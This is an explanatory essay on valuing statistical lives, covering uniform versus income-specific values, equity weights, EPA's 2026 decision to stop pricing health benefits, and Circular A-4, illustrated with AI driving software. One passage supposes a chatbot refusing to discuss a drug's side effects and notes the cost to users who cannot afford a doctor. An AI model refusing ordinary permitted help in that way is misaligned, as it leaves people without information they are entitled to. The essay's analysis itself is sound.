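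US agencies don't fully follow this principle either. From 2004 to 2008, EPA's air office used a VSL of $6.6 million in 2006 dollars, while the agency's official figure was $7.4 million. A death from dirty air therefore counted for 11% less than a death from dirty water. Today a pedestrian's death counts for more if it's caused by a car crash than by car exhaust, because DOT regulates car safety and uses a higher VSL than EPA, which regulates exhaust.

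One reason governments use a single value is to avoid insulting people. People take an official figure as a statement about their worth, even when economists mean it as a measure of willingness to pay. The outcry over the senior discount shows that this does real political harm. But people are insulted only if they see the number. An AI model that learned to give older people less protection might offend nobody for years while still harming them. If avoiding offence were the only reason for uniformity, hiding the differences would work as well as removing them.

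One reason governments use a single value is that it is easy to apply and check, though software could apply many values as easily as one. DOT also accepts that better data now allow separate estimates for some groups, so the shortage of evidence may ease.

Manipulation is a more lasting problem. Kniesner and Viscusi warned, in a passage the Commission quotes in the Federal Register, that an agency could pick whatever multiple makes a bad rule look worthwhile. A company with several group values to choose from could likewise pick the ones that justify the setting it already prefers. This is much harder to do with a single figure that someone else has published.

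**Redistribution.** A uniform value credits poor people with more than they would pay for their own safety, which looks like a transfer to them. Whether they actually gain depends on who pays. Making the cars in the example more cautious costs an average of $60 per user, and there are several ways to split that cost:

| Who pays | Lower-income user (values the change at $30) | Higher-income user (values it at $120) |
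|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $60 | Loses $30 | Gains $60 |
| In proportion to income ($24 and $96) | Gains $6 | Gains $24 |
| Higher-income users pay it all ($0 and $120) | Gains $30 | Breaks even |

In every row, the uniform value leads to the same decision, to slow all the cars down. Whether poorer users gain or lose depends only on how the cost is split. In the original example, each user lost their own time, so the first row applies and the uniform value leaves poorer users worse off. The case for separate values starts from that possibility.

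### Equal lives or equal years?

Even someone who is committed to equal treatment has to decide whether to count lives or years of life. HHS has a figure for each. A 40-year-old American can expect to live another 40.7 years. HHS discounts later years by 3% a year, which makes them equivalent to 23.1 years today, and then divides:

value of a life-year = VSL ÷ discounted remaining years = $14.1 million ÷ 23.1 ≈ $611,000

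Kearsley reports that the same calculation gives $1.03 million at a discount rate of 7%. The dollar value assigned to a year of life therefore depends heavily on the choice of discount rate.

The two figures give the same value only for a 40-year-old. The table applies them to people with different numbers of years left to live, using the 3% rate and treating those years as certain.

| Years left | Value of preventing the death, if lives count equally | Value of preventing the death, if years count equally | Implied value of each discounted year, if lives count equally |
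|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (a newborn) | $14.1 million | $18.3 million | $470,000 |
| 40.7 (a 40-year-old) | $14.1 million | $14.1 million | $610,000 |
| 10 | $14.1 million | $5.2 million | $1.65 million |
| 1 | $14.1 million | $0.6 million | $14.5 million |

The value of a life equals the value of a year multiplied by the number of years left, so when people have different numbers of years left, the value of a life and the value of a year can't both be the same for everyone. Counting years equally also brings back the senior discount, and makes it larger than the one EPA abandoned.

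Suppose that driving software can slow a car outside either a primary school or a care home, and that each option prevents one expected death for the same delay. The options are equally good if every life has the same value, but slowing outside the school is more than three times as good if every remaining year of life has the same value. Both rules are uniform, so the designer still has to choose between them.

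People's own choices don't support using the same value of a statistical life (VSL) or the same value per year of life for everyone, because both change with age. Kniesner and Viscusi put the value of a year of life at $516,000 on average and $686,000 at its peak. They favour the same VSL for all ages in most cases, but would value the years gained instead when a policy extends life only very briefly, such as a drug for terminally ill patients. The Food and Drug Administration has already done this.

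That seems sensible for the drug, but the boundary is hard to draw. Particle pollution appears to disproportionately harm people who are already ill, and an analyst often can't tell whether a victim lost three weeks or thirty years. EPA recommends against using life-years because the method assumes that every year has the same value, which some studies contradict.

### When a harm has no price

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Avoiding deaths from these pollutants has provided most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026).

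The change first appeared in a rule on new combustion turbines, which generate power for data centres and other users. EPA estimated the rule's cost to industry but merely listed some of the pollution's health effects. It argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported on an internal email that extends the policy to all new proposals from EPA's air office.

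The resulting analysis gives costs in dollars and changes in emissions in tons. EPA (2026) estimates that the rule's stricter limits will cost $19.4 million by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. The rule also loosens the limit for some large turbines. EPA's yearly estimates add up to anything from a net cut of 765 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, to a net increase of 220 tons. Without a dollar value per ton, nobody can tell from these numbers whether the rule is worth its cost.

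Leaving out the value of a harm can have the same effect as setting it to zero. Suppose a strict standard would cost $50 million and prevent ten deaths, while a weak one would cost $10 million and prevent two:

| Option | Net benefit at $12 million per death | Net benefit at $0 per death | Total when the analysis counts only costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict standard | $70 million | −$50 million | −$50 million |
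| Weak standard | $14 million | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| No standard | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last two columns are identical. In both, the best option is to have no standard at all, however many deaths it would prevent.

Officials can avoid this result if they look beyond the total. An official who knew that the strict standard would prevent eight more deaths for an extra $40 million could still choose it, which would imply a value of at least $5 million per death prevented. Milford suggests that EPA report avoided deaths and illnesses directly, partly because a dollar figure can obscure them. But the turbine analysis has no estimate of deaths either, so officials can't make this comparison.

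Totals that count only costs also make persuasive headlines. Trump administration officials have claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion from ending greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald, 2026) points out that the figure includes none of the benefits of those limits.

EPA is right that the health estimates are uncertain, and a single number can hide that. The usual remedy is to give a range. When EPA proposed the turbine rule in 2024, it gave low and high estimates of the benefits, based on two large studies of pollution and mortality. Uncertainty doesn't justify treating the benefit as zero, which is also a precise estimate and almost certainly too low.

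The agency was also much more tolerant of uncertainty about costs. It lacked the data to price the controls that smaller turbines would need, so it used the price of a different technology and noted that the resulting estimate was probably too high. Hubbell and Krupnick found only six lines on cost uncertainty in the whole analysis.

A value of zero for every life is uniform, but the harm from pollution still falls mostly on the people who breathe the most of it.

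The designers of an AI system can make the same omission by accident. If the penalties in a car's software cover collisions and delays but not noise, the car will drive noisily past a hospital at night to save one second. An official with a cost-only analysis can still read the list of health effects before deciding, but the software acts only on the penalties it has.

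## Would separate values serve each group better?

When every car in the driving-software example slows down, lower-income users give up $60 worth of time for protection they value at $30. A separate value for each group would avoid this loss. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2004) makes the general case for separate values in *Valuing Life*. He calls the agencies' uniform value "a serious mistake" and proposes a higher value for programmes that mostly benefit wealthy people and a lower one for programmes that mostly benefit poor people.

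### The argument for separate values

The argument has four premises:

1. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is meant to reflect what people would pay to reduce their own risks.
2. Poorer people would pay less than richer people, because they need the money for other things.
3. People who have to buy protection for more than they would willingly pay end up worse off.
4. A uniform value can force that purchase on anyone whose own value is below it.

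If all four are true, a government that wants to help poor people should use their own lower value of a statistical life (VSL) when it decides what to make them buy. Sunstein also wants VSL to vary between risks, with a higher value for programmes that prevent cancer.

The claim that people lose when they overpay for protection is the most open to doubt. It assumes they understand the risk, but a driver who doesn't know that a setting is dangerous may turn down protection well worth its price. It also assumes the people who get the protection pay for it. Sunstein raised both problems in 2004 and accepted that when others pay most of the cost, the right value for poor people might be higher than their own choices suggest.

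Sunstein later called cases in which the protected people do pay "Easy Cases". Forcing them to overpay makes them poorer and overrides their decision about how to spend their money. Suppose shops sell only safe cars and safer, more expensive cars, and poor people buy the safe ones. A government might have good reason to subsidise the safer cars, but it is much harder to see why it should ban the cheaper ones.

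Sunstein has also illustrated the point with Paretoville, an imaginary city of perfectly rational people. Heinzerling and a co-author replied that Paretoville is "a tiny hamlet in a big world". How widely the example applies depends on how often the people a rule protects also pay for it.

### Who pays decides who gains

*Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) works through five simplified cases. In most of them, poor people have a VSL of $1 million, wealthy people have one of $20 million, and the government uses $10 million for everyone. In the case about construction workers, the workers have a VSL of $2 million, and the people who pay for their safety have one of $15 million.

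| What the government does | Who pays | Effect of the $10 million value on poorer people |
|---|---|---|
| Funds local safety programmes | The government | Almost certainly helps |
| Requires safer cars | Each buyer | Harms |
| Protects construction workers | Wealthier people | Probably helps |
| Cuts air pollution | Mostly wealthy people | May well help |
| Cuts air pollution | Mostly poor people | Probably harms |

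The same sum explains every row:

gain to a person = (own VSL × reduction in risk) − own payment

For someone with a VSL of $1 million, removing a 1-in-100,000 risk is worth $10. If a car rule that removes this risk costs them $100, they lose $90. If it costs them $4 because wealthier people pay the rest, they gain $6. The government's VSL of $10 million affects only whether the rule goes ahead and isn't part of this calculation.

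When rich and poor share the cost, whether poor people gain also depends on who gets the benefits. Suppose poor people pay 49% of an $800 million bill and receive 2% of $1 billion in benefits. They pay $392 million for $20 million of benefits, so they lose even though wealthy people pay more than half. In Sunstein's opposite example, poor people pay 51% of $100 million and receive 98% of $2 billion, so they gain because they get $1.96 billion of benefits for $51 million.

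If the government priced those benefits at $10 million per life, it overstated their worth to the people who receive them. At poor people's own VSL, those benefits fall from $1.96 billion to $196 million. Poor people still come out well ahead, but in a closer case, an analyst who skipped this step could easily mistake a loss for a gain.

The construction case depends on Sunstein's questionable assumption that employers don't respond to the safety rule by cutting wages or jobs. If dangerous jobs pay extra, some of that extra pay should disappear when the jobs become safer, so the workers would pay for part of their own protection.

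### The driving example again

If users bear the cost themselves, the pooled value leaves each lower-income user $30 worse off and each higher-income user $60 better off. With separate values, only the higher-income users' cars slow down, so those users still gain $60 each and nobody loses.

For one user from each group, separate values therefore produce a total gain of $60, against $30 with the pooled value. This is the best result that group-specific valuation can achieve, and it depends on users paying for their own caution:

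| Who pays the lower-income user's $60 | Result for that user with the pooled value | Result for that user with separate values |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Loses $30 | No change |
| The user pays half | Breaks even | No change |
| Someone else | Gains $30 | No change |

The last column never changes because $30 of protection isn't worth $60, whoever pays. Separate values keep lower-income users from paying for protection that costs more than it is worth to them, but also deny them that protection when someone else would pay for it.

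A defender of separate values can reply that the extra safety is wasteful because a lower-income user would rather have the $60 in cash. Sunstein concedes that poor communities might likewise prefer money to a safety grant. This would be a good reply if the user were offered the cash, but a company that saves $60 by leaving a car on its faster setting is unlikely to pass the savings on to the owner.

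### Cameras in every car

Hemel (2022), in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, tested these ideas on a 2014 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The rule required rear-view cameras in new vehicles so that drivers would reverse over fewer people. The agency expected it to save 13 to 15 lives a year and prevent many injuries. It estimated the benefits at $265 million to $396 million a year and the costs at $546 million to $620 million, but went ahead partly because many of the victims are young children.

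NHTSA didn't estimate which income groups ultimately bear the rule's costs and receive its benefits, but Hemel did. Carmakers pass this kind of cost on to buyers roughly dollar for dollar, so Hemel divided the costs among income groups according to how many vehicles they own. About 41% of victims are close relatives of the driver, so Hemel also divided that share of the safety benefits by vehicle ownership and spread the other 59% evenly across the population.

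Hemel then valued the benefits in two ways. If VSL rises in proportion to income (an elasticity of one), the poorest households lose from the rule and the richest gain, whether a camera costs $43 (for a vehicle that already has a screen) or $132 (for one that doesn't). If VSL is the same for everyone, the poorest households gain, and the richest lose unless cameras are very cheap.

The two versions differ only in the monetary value they place on a poorer person's safety. For a household that has to pay for its own camera, the version with income-based values is the better guide, because it uses the trade-off the household would make. An analyst who used the uniform value could report that the rule helps poor people when many of them would rather have kept the money.

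That conclusion depends on carmakers passing the cost on to buyers. If their shareholders paid instead, poor households would get the safety almost free, because the richest tenth of US households own about 90% of the country's shares.

It is often hard to tell who pays for a rule. When the government limited how long lorry drivers could work without a break, the limit could have lowered drivers' pay, raised customers' prices or reduced company profits. Cleaner air can raise rents, so a poor tenant may pay a landlord for an improvement that a factory was supposed to pay for. Hemel defends the uniform value, partly because anyone using separate values would have to work out who pays under each rule.

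### Does a low figure mean that people want less safety?

Critics of separate values object that poor people offer less money to avoid harm because they have less of it. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, made this argument in *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* in early 2009, when Sunstein was about to take charge of reviewing US regulations. It warned that separate values would lead to stricter rules for protecting rich people than for protecting poor people. It also asked what would happen if studies found that racial minorities were willing to pay less, as some wage studies do.

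The Center is right that poor people's valuations are low because they are poor, and Sunstein agrees, but the two disagree about what follows. If poor people must pay for the protection, their poverty is a reason *not* to charge them $60 for something they value at $30, because they will miss the $60 more than a rich person would. If someone else pays, their poverty is a reason to ignore the $30 figure, which then shows only that they couldn't have bought the protection themselves.

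An example from Sunstein's *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007) shows the difference between giving people a benefit and making them pay for it. Jones is rich, already has a good television and would pay up to $1,000 for a new one. Smith is poor, has no television, would love one and would pay at most $75. Anyone with a spare television to give away should probably give it to Smith, even though Jones would pay over 13 times as much. But Smith would not benefit from being forced to buy one for $200.

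Some evidence suggests that poorer people want more safety than their VSL implies. Hemel cites Jeremy Horpedahl's analysis of US opinion surveys from 1981 to 2002, in which people with lower incomes often supported health and safety regulation more strongly than people with higher incomes, although support for environmental rules was slightly higher among richer people. This is a problem for anyone who claims to be sparing poor people from rules they dislike. The surveys are weaker evidence of what poor people would pay, because a person can support a safety rule on the assumption that companies will bear the cost.

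Deprivation can also change what people think is normal. Someone who has always worked around dangerous machines may ask for little extra safety because they are used to the danger. Similarly, if members of a group see insults about themselves every day, they might rate another one in an AI's output as mild, and a system that used their own ratings would then show them more insults.

### Who pays for an AI system's caution?

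Caution often takes up users' time, which changes the car example. The $60 cost assumed that both groups value their time equally. If they value it in proportion to their incomes, the same delay costs the lower-income user $24 and the higher-income user $96. Both groups would then want the slower car, since they value the protection at $30 and $120 respectively.

Separate values for both risk and time therefore lead to the same decision here as the pooled value. A designer who used separate VSLs but one value of time for everyone would leave lower-income users with faster cars and make each of them $6 worse off. An engineer could easily make this mistake by treating minutes as a neutral unit.

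The case for separate values is stronger when caution costs money. If safer driving needs a sensor that adds $60 a year to the price of the car, rich and poor owners pay the same, but the poor owners have less to spare. Car companies would probably pass on the cost of sensors as they do the cost of cameras.

The person harmed by a chatbot's caution is usually the user, who doesn't get an answer. A refusal to discuss a drug's side effects is a small nuisance for someone who can call a doctor that afternoon, but it could be a serious loss for someone who can't afford to see one. The second user might have a low VSL and be right to want a more helpful model, but the reason would be their lack of a doctor, which a VSL doesn't measure.

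Spending on testing and monitoring a model is a separate matter. If paying subscribers or investors cover it, free users benefit without paying, much like the poor communities in Sunstein's grant case. Free users should then want the company to use a high uniform value when it decides how much testing to do, regardless of what they would pay themselves.

Bystanders suffer when a system isn't cautious enough. A driver who speeds past a school to save a minute leaves children with much of the risk. Group-specific values would make this worse if the car's setting depended on its owner's income. The people near a poorer owner's car, who are often poor too, would get less protection because of what the owner was willing to pay. Hemel notes that reversing accidents tend to happen at the start or end of a trip, so the victims outside the family are likely to be neighbours and acquaintances.

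### How separate values go wrong

Many decisions affect several groups at once. A car may carry a rich passenger and a poor one, and both must travel at the same speed. NHTSA's rule applied to every new vehicle, and separate values would have made little difference to it. Using Hemel's middle cost estimate, the rule has a net cost of $37 million with the uniform value and $9 million with separate values. The net cost is lower with separate values because slightly more of the people saved live in richer households.

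Separate values become indefensible when a decision puts some people's lives against others'. Hemel imagines a runaway trolley that will hit either 99,999 average Americans or one chief executive who earns 100,000 times as much as each of them. If VSL rises in proportion to income, from $10 million for the average American, the totals are:

- 99,999 average Americans: 99,999 × $10 million = $999.99 billion
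- the chief executive: 100,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion

Adding up group-specific values of a statistical life (VSL) can favour one chief executive over a crowd. Economists would not recommend choosing this way, and could reply that VSL describes how people spend their own money on small risks. But software that minimises a total penalty based on those values would steer towards the crowd unless someone had written an exception.

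**Misassigned people.** A company also has to put each user in the right group. In the car example, a lower-income user whom the software treats as higher-income loses $30, and a higher-income user whom it treats as lower-income misses a gain of $60. If the software misplaces a fraction *e* of each group, the total for one user from each group is:

gain = $60 × (1 − e) − $30 × e = $60 − $90e

The pooled value gives $30 without classifying anyone. Separate values do better only if the software misclassifies fewer than a third of users. Even then, the lower-income users it misclassifies are worse off than if the company had changed none of the cars.

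Companies could misclassify more than a third of their users, because they rarely know users' incomes and would have to guess from something else. Hemel considers vehicle type as a possible proxy. Half of SUV buyers have household incomes above $75,000, compared with 43% of sedan and truck buyers. If equal numbers of people bought each kind, software that treated SUV drivers as rich and everyone else as poor would misclassify about 47% of buyers. The gain in the example would fall to about $18, well below the gain from the pooled value.

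Better proxies, such as postcode or purchase history, can also reveal race or age, which creates legal problems. Asking directly is no easier. Hemel points out that a camera rule based on income might require car dealers to check customers' tax returns, and that richer buyers could get around it by buying camera-free cars second-hand. Owners of self-driving cars also sell them, lend them and share them with their families.

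Separate values could lock in a group's disadvantage. If a million lower-income users' cars stay on the faster setting, there are ten more deaths a year than if all those cars were slowed down. Those users keep $60 each, which they prefer to the added safety. But serious crashes also injure people and reduce their families' earnings, and a lower income means a lower VSL. If the company later recalculates each group's figure, it could conclude that this group wants even less protection. Data on how people use the product could also mislead the company, because users who never had the cautious setting can't show that they would have kept it.

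People who know that their survey answers will decide how much protection they get have a reason to exaggerate, at least if someone else is paying. Pooling all users' answers weakens that incentive. If a group makes up a tenth of users and all its members add $1 million to their answers, the pooled value of a statistical life (VSL) rises by only $100,000, while the group's own VSL would rise by $1 million. If the company charges each group according to its stated value, people instead have an incentive to understate it. Wage studies are less vulnerable, because a worker who pretends to care more about safety has to turn down higher pay.

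Separate values are also easy to misread. EPA dropped its "senior death discount" after a public outcry in defence of older people, but Hemel found that the discount was in effect a premium for them. EPA started with a lower VSL for older people, but it then converted the figures into values per year of life and assumed that everyone killed by particle pollution lost about five years. Older people had a higher value per year, so EPA ended up valuing each avoided death at about $1.4 million for people over 65 and $880,000 for younger people. If a federal agency's published analysis could cause that much confusion, a company would struggle to explain a table of group values inside its software.

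### Letting each person choose

If the aim is to respect what people would pay, a company can often let them decide. It could offer everyone the cautious driving setting and explain that the setting costs about $60 a year in time and removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Users who value the protection at $120 would accept, and those who value it at $30 would decline. This produces the full $60 gain from separate values without the company needing to know anyone's income.

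Individual choice also works for people who are unlike the rest of their group. A cautious person on $30,000 can choose the slower car, and an impatient person on $120,000 can choose the faster one. Group-specific values would assign both the wrong car even if the company put them in the correct income groups.

People may still choose badly. Few people understand intuitively what 1 in 100,000 means, and many users never change a default, so the company's choice of default matters a great deal. Experience can also change people's minds. Hemel describes a survey by Sunstein in which at least 74% of respondents with a camera and screen would have demanded more than the equipment's price to give it up. NHTSA had expected only 73% of new vehicles to have cameras without the rule, so some people who wouldn't have bought one might have been glad of it later. The survey probably overstates how much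 people value the cameras, because people tend to name higher figures when asked about giving something up.

Letting people choose works best when the chooser bears both the risk and the cost. An adult who wants a chatbot to be blunt about their own diagnosis meets that condition fairly well, but someone who wants it to be less careful about explaining how to poison a neighbour does not. The camera rule falls in between. It partly benefits the buyer's own family, but 59% of victims are not close relatives of the driver, and more than a third of the people killed between 2007 and 2011 were under 20.

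In the car example, the effect on bystanders can decide which setting is justified. Suppose the cautious setting also removes a 1-in-200,000 yearly risk of death for people outside the car. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, that is worth $71, which exceeds the $60 cost even without the benefit to the user. The cautious setting is then justified for every car, including those whose owners would decline it.

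Lower-income users would still lose $30 each, which is a reason to make caution cheaper for them. But Sunstein's argument is no longer a reason to exempt them from paying, because they would be paying to stop endangering other people rather than to buy their own safety at a price based on someone else's valuation. A company could still let users choose an even more cautious setting, as long as the slower cars didn't create new risks for anyone else.

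Passengers complicate even this, because the owner chooses a speed profile for everyone in the car, including a child who has no income and has never answered a survey.

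## How do equity weights work, and what do they change?

An analyst who uses separate values accepts poorer people's lower willingness to pay without adjusting it. Equity weights adjust for the part of that gap that comes from measuring well-being in dollars. Each dollar matters more to a poorer person, so they will pay fewer dollars to avoid the same loss of well-being.

### Deriving the weight

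The calculation starts from an assumption about how fast extra money loses its value. Economists usually assume that when income rises by 1%, the well-being from one more dollar falls by a fixed percentage. That percentage is the elasticity of marginal utility, written ε. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to 1 ÷ income^ε. Dividing its value to a particular person by its value at some reference income gives the person's weight:

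weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^ε

Someone at the reference income has a weight of 1. Someone with half that income has a weight of 2 if ε is 1, and 4 if ε is 2. If ε is 0, everyone has a weight of 1, as in ordinary unweighted cost-benefit analysis.

Economists estimate ε from choices such as how much people save and how much insurance they buy. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from a recent meta-analysis. Across that range, the weight for someone on a quarter of the reference income rises from 5.3 to 16.

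The formula also produces very large weights at very low incomes. With a reference income of $60,000 and ε at 1.4, a person living on $1,000 a year has a weight of about 309. Acland limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5, partly so that effects on the very poor don't overwhelm effects on everyone else, and admits that these limits are arbitrary.

### What weights do to the value of a life

In the driving example, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $3 million for users with incomes of $30,000 and $12 million for those with incomes of $120,000. The table applies equity weights to those figures, and then to the pooled VSL of $7.5 million, using a reference income of $60,000 in both cases.

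| ε | Weights (lower-income, higher-income) | Users' own VSLs after weighting | Pooled VSL after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | $3 million and $12 million | $7.5 million and $7.5 million |
| 1 | 2 and 0.5 | $6 million and $6 million | $15 million and $3.75 million |
| 1.4 | 2.64 and 0.38 | $7.9 million and $4.5 million | $19.8 million and $2.8 million |

At an elasticity of 1, weighting people's own valuations produces a uniform value. This happens because the example assumes that VSL rises in proportion to income, so each halving of income halves the VSL and doubles the weight. If η stands for the income elasticity of VSL, the general rule is:

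weighted VSL = VSL at the reference income × (income ÷ reference income)^(η − ε)

The weighted VSL is the same for everyone only when η and ε are equal. Suppose ε is 1.4 and the VSL at an income of $60,000 stays at $6 million. If η is 0.6, the weighted VSL is $10.4 million for lower-income users and $3.4 million for higher-income users. If η is 1.7, the figures are $4.9 million and $7.4 million, so higher-income users' lives still count for more after weighting meant to help the poor.

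A mismatch between the two elasticities matters most at extreme incomes. In Hemel's trolley example, a chief executive who earns 100,000 times the average has a VSL of $1 trillion, so that one life could outweigh a crowd's. Weighting at ε = 1 reduces this VSL to $10 million, the same as everyone else's, but weighting at ε = 1.4 reduces it to $100,000. Software that minimised the weighted total would then run over 99 such executives to save one average American.

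The last column of the table corrects for income twice. A pooled VSL already values reductions in lower-income users' risk of death at more than they would pay, and the equity weight then raises that value again. At ε = 1.4, a lower-income user's life counts seven times as much as a higher-income user's. A designer who wants lives to count equally can use a uniform VSL or apply weights to people's own VSLs, but not both.

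### Costs need weights too

When every car slows down, the unweighted gain for one user from each group is $30, whoever pays. Weighting makes the result depend on how users split the bill:

| Who pays | Unweighted gain | Gain at ε = 1 | Gain at ε = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $60 | $30 | −$30 | −$56 |
| In proportion to income ($24 and $96) | $30 | $24 | $25 |
| Higher-income users pay it all ($0 and $120) | $30 | $60 | $79 |

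At ε = 1.4, the weighted benefits are about $125 in every row ($30 × 2.64 plus $120 × 0.38). If each user pays $60, the weighted costs are $181, mostly because the lower-income user's $60 counts as $158. With this equal split, weighted costs exceed weighted benefits at any elasticity above 0.5, a value well below the usual estimates. If the higher-income user pays the whole $120, the weighted cost is $45.

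These results assume one setting for all cars. If the company can set each car separately and owners pay for their own caution, weights make no difference, because the same weight multiplies each owner's costs and benefits. The lower-income user's comparison of $30 with $60 becomes $79 with $158, and the answer is still no. Weighting then leads to the same settings as separate values.

An engineer who weighted only the benefits would get the settings backwards. At ε = 1.4, the lower-income user's protection would appear to be worth $79 and the higher-income user's $45. Because the unweighted cost is $60, the software would slow the lower-income user's car but not the higher-income user's. The lower-income user would lose $30, and the higher-income user would miss a gain of $60.

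Governments make a milder version of this mistake when they combine a uniform VSL with unweighted costs, because this adjusts the benefits for income but not the costs. In the example, weighting at ε = 1 produces a uniform VSL of $6 million. At that value, a cautious setting that costs each user $60 just breaks even, but it loses $30 if the analyst weights the costs in the same way.

The choice of reference income doesn't change any decision as long as every cost and benefit is weighted. At ε = 1, doubling the reference income to $120,000 doubles them all. But it also raises the common VSL from $6 million to $12 million, so a weighted VSL from one analysis isn't comparable with unweighted dollars in another.

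### Adding up well-being

Equity weights are a simple way to apply a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by combining the well-being of everyone affected. A **utilitarian** function adds up well-being. A **prioritarian** function gives extra importance to people who are badly off. It converts each person's well-being into a score that rises more slowly as well-being increases, then adds up the scores. The usual equity weight is utilitarian because it only converts dollars into well-being. A prioritarian would increase the poorer person's weight further.

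In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) worked out how these functions value a small reduction in someone's risk of death. In their model, a person with wealth *c* has well-being *u(c)* if alive and *v(c)* if dead, where *v* reflects the value of leaving money to others. The gain from surviving is *u(c) − v(c)*. VSL is that gain divided by the value of an extra dollar to the person. An extra dollar is worth less to the rich, which raises their VSL.

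Utilitarianism removes the division, but it still doesn't treat rich and poor equally. Adler and colleagues assume, as is standard, that money does more for people while they are alive than after they die. A richer person therefore loses more by dying, so a utilitarian puts a higher value on preventing that person's death.

Some invented numbers show how prioritarianism can change this. Say a rich person has a well-being of 100 alive and 50 dead, and a poor person 10 and 5. A utilitarian values saving the rich person at 50 and the poor person at 5. A prioritarian who uses the logarithm as the curve values saving them equally, because ln 100 − ln 50 and ln 10 − ln 5 are both 0.69. A square-root curve flattens more slowly and still favours the rich person, while a curve of −1 ÷ well-being values saving the poor person ten times as much as saving the rich one.

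A prioritarian also has to decide when to apply the curve. The *ex post* version applies it to how each person's life turns out, and the *ex ante* version applies it to each person's prospects beforehand. With the logarithm, the rich person's safety and the poor person's safety have equal value under both versions in this example. But under the *ex ante* version, reducing the risk to someone with a 50% chance of survival has about a third more value than reducing the risk to someone with a 99% chance, because the first person has worse prospects.

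| Method | Equal for rich and poor? | Equal for people in more and less danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted cost-benefit analysis | No, favours the rich | No, favours those in more danger |
| Utilitarian | No, favours the rich | Yes |
| *Ex ante* prioritarian | Depends on the curves | No, favours those in more danger |
| *Ex post* prioritarian | Depends on the curves | Yes |

Under the model's standard assumptions, only the *ex post* prioritarian function can pass both tests, and only with particular curves. Utilitarianism also passes both if one assumption is relaxed so that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person dead or alive. Adler and colleagues consider this plausible for someone who is well insured. Under that assumption, everyone gains the same amount from surviving, and η equals ε.

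Under the standard assumptions, η can't be lower than ε when the risk of death is small. For each 1% rise in income, the value of a dollar falls by ε percent and the gain from surviving doesn't fall, so VSL has to rise by at least ε percent. Yet the published figures are often around 0.6 for η and well above 1 for ε, which can't both be right within this model. So when weighting at 1.4 appears to show that poorer users' lives deserve *more* protection, as it did in the driving example, the result comes from combining inconsistent values of η and ε rather than from utilitarian logic.

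Adler and colleagues examine a proposal to simply give each person whatever weight makes their life count equally, and find that it does not work. If the weights stay attached to particular people, swapping two people's wealth and risks changes the total, even though the population has the same mix of wealth and risks as before. If the weights move with people's circumstances, the total can stay the same when some people become richer and nobody becomes worse off.

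### Circular A-4

For just over a year, official guidance allowed US agencies to use equity weights. The guidance was in a revision of Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions to regulators on cost-benefit analysis. OMB published a draft in April 2023 and the final version that November, replacing the 2003 version.

Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, found few differences between the two versions on equity weights. Both recommended an elasticity of 1.4 and let agencies decide whether to use weights. An agency that used weights also had to publish the unweighted figures. It could present the weighted estimate as its main one, but the final version ruled this out where the weighted estimate was less informative about a rule's effect on welfare. A new footnote let agencies use a different elasticity where it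 suited a particular rule.

OMB based each group's weight on the ratio of its median income to the national median. With a national median of $75,000, a household on $25,000 has a weight of 4.7 and one on $400,000 about 0.1.

Deaths needed separate treatment because agencies already valued them with a uniform VSL. In the final version, OMB told agencies not to weight those values. It reasoned that VSL rises with income at the same rate as the value of a dollar falls (η = ε in the formula above), so a uniform VSL already includes the weights.

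The instruction was sensible because it prevented the double correction that produces $19.8 million and $2.8 million in the driving example. OMB's reason for it was weaker, because it needed the elasticities to match. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (Viscusi 2025) lists five sets of estimates of η relevant to the United States, one at 1.4 and the others from 0.25 to 0.63. OMB could have defended equal values for equal lives as a moral choice, whether or not the elasticities matched.

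In 2024 Acland, then at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Others had little time to follow, because the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most other final rules only from January 2025, the month the Trump administration rescinded it.

Viscusi thinks a centrist Democratic administration would probably have dropped the weights too. That is a guess, but opposition went beyond one party's officials. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against the weights.

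### The dispute over weights

Viscusi, one of OMB's peer reviewers, wanted the section on weights removed, partly because agencies already redistribute when they use a uniform VSL. If VSL rises in proportion to income, the average VSL is 1.9 times that of a worker at the 10th percentile of income, 1.2 times the median Black worker's and 1.3 times the median Hispanic worker's. Viscusi argued that OMB had ignored this premium.

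He was right about deaths, and OMB's exemption largely addressed his point. The premium doesn't apply to higher car prices or lower wages, where a poor household's dollar counts the same as a rich one's unless someone weights it. It also doesn't help people who have to pay for their own protection, like the lower-income drivers who lose $30.

A deeper objection is that people's choices don't show how one person's well-being compares with another's. Economists can work out from someone's choices how quickly money loses its value to that person, but two people could make identical choices while one of them gets twice as much well-being from everything. A formula that sets weights from income alone has to assume that people with the same income get the same benefit from a dollar.

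This limit also applies to unweighted analysis. Adler and colleagues show that, for small changes, adding up unweighted dollars is the same as adding up people's changes in well-being after dividing each by the well-being that person gets from an extra dollar. At an elasticity of 1, a unit of well-being for someone on $120,000 then counts four times as much as a unit for someone on $30,000. An analyst who doubts that well-being can be compared between people has no particular reason to prefer that ratio.

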